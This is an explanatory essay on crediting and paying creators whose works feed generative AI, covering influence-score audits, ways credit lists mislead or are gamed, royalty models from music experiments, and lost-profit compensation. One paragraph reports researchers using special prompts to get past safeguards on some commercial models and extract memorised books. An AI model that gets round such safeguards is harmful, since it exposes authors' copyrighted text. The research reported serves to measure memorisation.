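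If the model learned the mistake in training, identifying the source is less useful. Lemley and Cooper explain that removing information from a trained model is very difficult, perhaps impossible, and that trying can damage the model in unexpected ways. The developer may have to filter the outputs instead.

Developers also have an incentive to give too little credit, because crediting a song for an output gives the song's owner evidence that the model had access to it. This is a reason to check developers' own credit lists before relying on them in a dispute.

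An author can check for memorised text from outside by entering the opening of a book and comparing the model's continuation with the real one. However, a commercial system may filter memorised text out of its outputs. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which researchers extracted large portions of books from some commercial systems. The researchers needed specially designed prompts to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. An author would need the developer's data, and probably a retrained model, to prove an influence that leaves no recognisable copy.

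Creators can use a log of inputs to see which of their rights may be involved. Recorded music usually has one copyright in the composition and another in the recording. Kim and colleagues' system treats the prompt, which sets the timbre, as a use of the recording, and the context, which sets the harmony, as a use of the composition. They based this division on their experiments with the model, not on copyright law, so a court might divide the uses differently.

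An independent auditor needs the most access. To check the credit for one output, the auditor needs the exact version of the model, the full prompt, any retrieved documents, the sampling settings and the random numbers. To check credit given to training data, the auditor also needs the dataset and enough computing power to retrain the model. Even then, a rerun might not match the original. Lemley and Cooper note that changing the hardware or the numerical precision can alter which token ranks first, so even a program that always picks the most probable token can give a different output. An auditor should therefore rerun the system many times with and without the data item and compare the results.

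Auditing the system as a whole is harder than auditing one output. Cohen and Zhang's hidden-string model shows that an outsider might need an impractical number of queries to find the one text that the correct credit depends on.

### How credit lists can mislead

A developer can change who gets credit by choosing what counts as one data item. A photographer with 5,000 pictures in the training set might get no credit if the developer tests them one at a time, even if removing all 5,000 would change the output a great deal. The developer's choice of cutoff for influence scores can also change who gets credit. A list of credited items is hard to interpret unless the developer publishes both choices.

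Dai and Gifford point out that a developer with an ablatable model could also keep generating pictures until one has a small enough counterfactual radius, and they describe such pictures as guaranteed to be unattributable. A company could sell them with a certificate that removing any single artist's work from the training data would have made almost no difference. For the picture based on 30 similar seascapes, the certificate would be accurate even if the picture closely imitated all of them.

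A credit list can pass a removal test and still lead to the wrong owner. In Kim and colleagues' audit, removing one recording from the inputs always prevented a copy, but the copied music belonged to someone other than that recording's owner.

People who supply data can manipulate credit as well. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, four planted words moved a citation to an irrelevant passage. This suggests that a website owner could gain citations by filling pages with phrases that chatbots are likely to use, much as some owners already do with search terms to rank higher in search results. The extra citations would bring visitors and apparent authority to pages that contributed nothing to the answers.

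Someone can also gain credit by adding duplicates. In the three-work example, A raises the probability of output 1 by 0.28. Suppose someone adds nine copies of A under another name, and any one of the ten is enough for the full effect. The Shapley value gives each copy 0.028, so the copier gets 0.252 and the author gets 0.028. The plain removal test would give both zero. Merging the copies into one data item before scoring prevents this, but the developer has to recognise them first, which is difficult if the copier has paraphrased the text or changed the key of the song. The developer also has to find out which version came first, and a copied file may have no reliable record of that.

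## Paying creators according to credit scores

A service that names the works behind each output could also pay their owners. Each time it sold a generated song, it would divide part of the price among the owners of the credited works, according to the works' influence scores. Pressure to pay creators is growing, and an Australian parliamentary committee has backed payment for those whose work trains AI, as Bansal (2026) reports in *AI is learning from creators' work*. However, most ways of paying creators don't need influence scores, and today's scores may be too unreliable to base payments on.

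### Several ways to divide the same money

Suppose a service uses the three-work model from earlier. It sells 900 copies of output 1 and 100 copies of output 2 at $1 each, and passes 10 per cent of the revenue on to creators. That leaves $90 for output 1 and $10 for output 2. Removing A lowers the probability of output 1 by 0.28 and removing B lowers it by 0.01, so payment per output splits the $90 into $86.90 for A and $3.10 for B. C gets the $10 from output 2. A shared pool with equal shares would give each creator $33.33. Under either scheme, creators earn more when the service sells more. With a flat licence fee, the developer and each owner agree on a sum in advance, and it doesn't change with sales.

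Payments made in proportion to scores don't show how large the scores are. If the effects of A and B on output 1 were both a thousand times smaller, A would still get $86.90. With attribution decay, a service with a very large model might divide all its payments according to differences that nobody could see or hear.

A one-off settlement pays for each work once, usually to end a lawsuit. The Rio Times reports that Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. The claims concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, so an author qualifies for payment on the same basis whether Anthropic's Claude models can reproduce the book at length or the book has no detectable effect on their answers.

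*What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares how the music industry already pays for music. ASCAP and BMI, which license songs on behalf of songwriters and publishers, charge fixed fees for blanket licences. Spotify divides royalties according to the number of streams. Streams are easy to count because the service logs which recording each listener plays. A music generator has a comparable record only if, like MixAudio, it logs the recordings that users supply. A platform that pays for training data according to its effect on outputs has to rely on estimates of that effect.

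### Informativeness and the royalty rate

Zhang and colleagues make the form of payment depend on how good those estimates are. They score a musician's or label's whole catalogue, since all the money for it goes to one payee. Their contract combines a fixed fee with a royalty:

payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × score × platform revenue.

The platform credits the catalogue with the score multiplied by the revenue. How far the platform should trust the score depends on the score's *informativeness*, the covariance between the score and the catalogue's true contribution, divided by the variance of the score. Informativeness is the slope of a straight line that predicts the contribution from the score, so it is 0.5 if the true contribution rises by half a unit on average when the score rises by one.

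When the errors are random and unrelated to the true contribution, informativeness equals s/(1 + s). Here s is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true contributions divided by the variance of the errors. The royalty rule is then

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1.

Risk aversion measures how strongly a creator prefers a steady income to a variable one with the same average. At a risk aversion of 2, the rule gives these rates.

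| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Royalty rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 45% |
| No errors | 1 | 50% |

The model measures each score as the difference from its average, so the royalty raises the payment in months when the catalogue earns more credit than usual and lowers it when the catalogue earns less. If the platform credits a catalogue with $10,000 more than usual, a royalty rate of 2.4 per cent adds about $240 to that month's payment, and a rate of 25 per cent adds $2,500.

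### Why a platform would rather pay a fixed fee

Zhang and colleagues prove that a platform interested only in profit should offer no royalty, however accurate its scores are. Suppose a musician would license a catalogue for a guaranteed $10,000 a month, but the platform instead proposes a royalty that makes the payment vary with a standard deviation of $500. In the model, the cost of this risk to the musician is half the risk aversion multiplied by the variance. With a risk aversion of 2 and payments counted in thousands of dollars, that is 0.5² = 0.25, or $250. The musician will accept the royalty only if the average payment rises to $10,250. The platform would then pay $250 more a month on average, and the musician would be no better off.

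The royalty rule has a different goal, which is to maximise the covariance between payments and true contributions, minus the cost of the risk. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a benchmark for platforms, auditors or regulators who want pay to match contribution, and say that it does not maximise profit.

The rate therefore depends on the weight given to the covariance. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, doubling that weight would raise the rate from 2.4 to 4.8 per cent. The rate also depends on the unit of money, because the rule subtracts a cost in dollars from a covariance in squared dollars. If the musician in the example had a risk aversion of 2 with payments counted in single dollars, the same royalty would require an extra $250,000 a month. So the rates in the table are useful for comparing creators or scoring methods, but not for setting the percentage a platform pays a particular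 musician.

Royalties might also encourage musicians to make better recordings. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues let creators choose how much effort to put in, and the best royalty rate for three example creators rises to about 98 per cent. Above a certain rate, effort falls again because the income becomes too risky. This argument applies only to future music, since royalties can't improve albums that have already been recorded.

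### Leaving out one catalogue at a time

To measure informativeness, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an open audio generator, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They repeated this 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. For each of 200 pieces generated by the full model, they defined the true contribution of an artist's catalogue as how much the loss on that piece rose when the model was trained without the catalogue. They compared these results with scores from two gradient-based methods, EK-FAC and D-TRAK (a version of TRAK for diffusion models).

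EK-FAC and D-TRAK both did badly. The correlation between the artists' ranking by score and their ranking by true contribution averaged 0.05 for each method, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The ordinary correlation, which also takes the size of the scores into account, was 0.19 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for D-TRAK. Zhang and colleagues put the median creator's signal-to-noise ratio at about 0.05.

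They consider royalties worthwhile at a ratio of about 1. The rule gives a small royalty at any positive informativeness, but at this threshold royalties become a large part of the payment. No artist reached the threshold with EK-FAC, and only one, a classical musician with 31 tracks, reached it with D-TRAK. EK-FAC gave that musician's scores the opposite sign. Even with D-TRAK, the musician qualified for a royalty-based contract only at a risk aversion of 1 or less.

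The methods' scores also differed in scale. When the true contribution rose by one unit, the score typically changed by about 8,000 units with EK-FAC and about 5 with D-TRAK. A platform that paid a fixed amount per point would therefore pay over a thousand times as much with EK-FAC. Dividing a fixed pool in proportion to the scores would solve this if the change in score per unit of contribution were the same for every artist, but it varied between artists. For six artists with EK-FAC and three with D-TRAK, the score fell as the true contribution rose.

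Zhang and colleagues call the two methods equivalent in ranking, which is slightly misleading. They mean that both rankings match the true one about equally badly, which could happen even if the two rankings don't resemble each other.

The results were similar for a model that generates melodies and chords as written symbols. Zhang and colleagues trained it further on music by 100 artists and tested 500 outputs with two methods, LoGra and TRAK. No artist reached the threshold, and typical ratios were about a tenth of it. The two methods' scales differed by a factor of about ten trillion.

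The true contributions in the audio experiment are uncertain. The loss rose in 97.6 per cent of cases when a catalogue was missing, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the measurement works. But the full model had generated the pieces, so any other model might predict them slightly less well, even one trained on the same 22 catalogues. Only one of the 23 models was trained on all the catalogues, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a missing artist from the effect of retraining. Random differences between models would also make accurate scores look noisy, so the scores may be somewhat more informative than measured.

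It is also unclear how the results would change for a commercial generator. The experiment took Stable Audio Open, which had already learned from a large collection, and trained it further on only 475 tracks. In a model trained on millions of tracks, one musician's effect could be much harder to detect. Larger catalogues produced more variable effects in the experiment, which makes them easier to score, so record labels might qualify for royalties long before individual musicians do.

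### How much better the scores would have to be

Zhang and colleagues find that, by their fairness measure, current scores provide about 10 per cent of the benefit that perfect scores would. They say that reaching 50 per cent would require improving the signal-to-noise ratio 25- to 40-fold, raising its median from about 0.05 to about 1. But an increase from 0.05 to 1 is only 20-fold, and their formulas give different targets.

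Their main formula for the loss from imperfect scores is

loss = variance of credited revenue × (1 − informativeness)² / (2 × risk aversion).

At a ratio of 0.05, the squared term is 0.91, so the scores provide about 9 per cent of the possible benefit, close to the reported figure. If the variance stays the same, the loss falls to half when informativeness reaches 0.29. That requires a ratio of 0.41, about eight times as high as 0.05.

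But the variance should fall as scores improve, because better scores contain less noise. A formula in the paper's appendix on competition accounts for this and makes the benefit proportional to informativeness. Reaching half the benefit then requires a ratio of exactly 1. The appendix that compares EK-FAC and D-TRAK as competing platforms uses the square of informativeness instead, which would require a ratio of 2.4, or a 48-fold improvement. The improvement needed is therefore much less certain than the range of 25 to 40 suggests, although even an eightfold improvement would be large.

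Competition between platforms may not produce accurate credit scores. In a model where each musician licenses a catalogue to only one platform, a platform whose scores are less accurate than its rival's earns nothing from improving them until it overtakes the rival. Before that, the improvement only lets musicians demand more from the leading platform.

### Who calculates the scores

Paying people according to a score gives them a reason to change it. Zhang and colleagues consider musicians who can alter their own scores before the platform uses them. These musicians have no reason to add random noise, which would only make their income less steady. But they would earn more by raising every score, so the platform has to prevent this by monitoring.

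A musician could also use a subtler trick and move every score closer to the average without changing the average. The musician then earns the same amount over time, but more steadily. In the earlier example, the platform pays an extra $250 a month to compensate for variable payments. If the musician secretly halves the variation, the standard deviation falls from $500 to $250, and the cost of the risk to the musician falls from $250 to $62.50. The platform still pays the extra $250, so the musician gains $187.50 a month.

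Zhang and colleagues prove that no contract that combines a fixed fee with a proportional royalty can remove this incentive. The musicians with the most accurate scores have the most to gain relative to the loss that scoring errors cause. A platform can check whether a musician's scores vary less than they did when it first calibrated them. If the musician has reduced the spread by at least 30 per cent, this test detects it at least 95 per cent of the time after 50 payment periods, which is more than four years of monthly payments.

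Zhang and colleagues want the platform to calculate the scores, which stops musicians from editing them. But the platform pays the royalties, so it benefits when scores are low. It could choose whichever scoring method leads to lower royalties, and musicians usually can't repeat the calculation without access to the model.

An outside auditor could help with both problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest an independent firm, a collecting society or a body set up by regulators. They also want platforms to disclose how informative the scores are for each creator. In their model, musicians who overestimate the accuracy of their scores put in too much effort, while those who underestimate it may turn down contracts that would benefit both sides.

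A platform could run EK-FAC correctly and still get scores that were thousands of times too large. An auditor who only checked the calculation would miss this error. To detect it, the auditor would have to retrain the model without a sample of catalogues. The auditor would also have to check the catalogues for duplicates of other people's songs.

### What the fixed fee pays for

If royalties are only a small part of the payment, most of a musician's income from the platform comes from the fixed fee. In Zhang and colleagues' model, this fee depends little on the musician's contribution. The platform offers the lowest amount that the musician will accept, which depends on what the musician could earn without the licence. Generated music competes with the musician's own and reduces those earnings, so the better the generator replaces a musician, the less the platform has to pay for the catalogue.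 Most musicians can't bargain for a share of the profits, but a major label can if the platform can't replace its catalogue.

If the platform offers everyone the same contract, the musicians with the best alternatives leave first, and Zhang and colleagues expect many of them to be the most distinctive ones. With music from both a reggae producer and a classical composer, the platform might generate a mixture that neither style would allow alone. Losing several such musicians could then harm the platform more than the sum of the individual losses. This is plausible for music, but the experiments didn't test it.

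Payments based on outputs also don't cover some of the ways a platform can make money. It could use its generator to produce training music for another model, or license that music to other companies. Paying the original musicians by score would then require tracing their contributions through both models, and the errors at each stage would add up. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to include an upfront fee.

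The money may not reach the people who made the music, either. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports on a study of licensing under EU copyright law. Licence fees go to whoever holds the rights, often a publisher or label, and the study examines levies on AI and residual rights as other ways to pay creators. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, similarly warn that agreements between music and AI companies do not show that musicians consented or received fair pay. More accurate scores wouldn't change this, because a "creator" in Zhang and colleagues' model can be a record label, and the model doesn't cover how the label shares the money with its artists.

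### Paying for lost profits

In *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans proposes paying creators for the profits they lose to AI, regardless of how much they contributed to it. Developers could train on any work without permission. If the resulting system harmed a creator commercially, the developer would have to pay the difference between what the creator would have earned if the AI had not existed and what they actually earned.

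Gans returned to the proposal in an October 2026 essay, *Permission to Learn*. According to *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026), the essay limits payment to losses above some threshold and rules out statutory damages for training copies. Statutory damages are fixed sums per work that US courts can award without proof of loss. Suppose an illustrator earned $35,000 in a year but would have earned $50,000 without AI, a loss of $15,000. The developer would owe the full $15,000 if the threshold were $10,000, and nothing if it were $20,000.

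*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) favours ordinary copyright for a small model trained on a few known works, because the owner and the developer can agree on a price. A large model uses so many works that each is worth little to the developer, and nobody can tell in advance which creators it will harm. Gans assumes that negotiation is impossible in such cases and shows that, under this assumption, paying creators afterwards can be better for society overall than either full copyright protection or none.

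The assumption fits millions of scattered web pages better than it fits a record label's catalogue, and some labels have already signed agreements with AI music companies. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* instead proposes a new exclusive right to license works for AI training, on the expectation that the market will produce reasonable revenue sharing once owners can refuse permission.

Paying for lost profits has a large advantage over influence scores because it depends on what would have happened without the AI, so nobody has to work out what the AI would have produced without a particular work. If the 30 similar seascapes from earlier were by 30 different painters who had all lost customers to the model, Gans's rule could compensate every one of them, while a removal test would give each of them zero.

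The rule can also give a creator nothing when the model relied heavily on their work. Brinsa reports that several of Gans's books were in Books3, the collection of pirated books, and that Gans thinks this doesn't show what they contributed to any model or whether they lost a sale. An economist writing for Bowdoin goes further and argues that AI companies profit from a separate market for predictions, not from sales that copyright owners have lost. A chatbot might even lead someone to buy a book it mentions, and the author would then have no loss to claim, however often the chatbot drew on the book.

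Gans accepts that nobody can measure lost profits perfectly and that smaller creators may struggle to get what they are owed. Brinsa thinks the second problem undermines the proposal. A novelist whose income has fallen would have to use what remains to pay experts to show that AI was responsible. The formal model avoids this by assuming that everyone learns each creator's loss once the AI is in use. If valid claims cost too much to bring, creators lose the security meant to keep them working, and developers have less reason to stop their models from reproducing other people's work.

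Gans's payments would require new legislation. But he also presents the idea as a way for courts to assess market harm under existing fair use law, and he has filed a brief in the litigation against OpenAI. Brinsa points out that a court could declare training lawful while Congress never creates the payments. Creators would then lose their claim over training and get nothing in return.

Overdetermination can also arise across companies. If three companies sell similar image generators, an illustrator's clients might have left even if any one of the three had never existed. Each company could then truthfully say that its own product had cost the illustrator very little. To avoid this, the law would have to require comparing the illustrator's income with what it would have been without any of the generators, and provide some way to divide the compensation among the companies.
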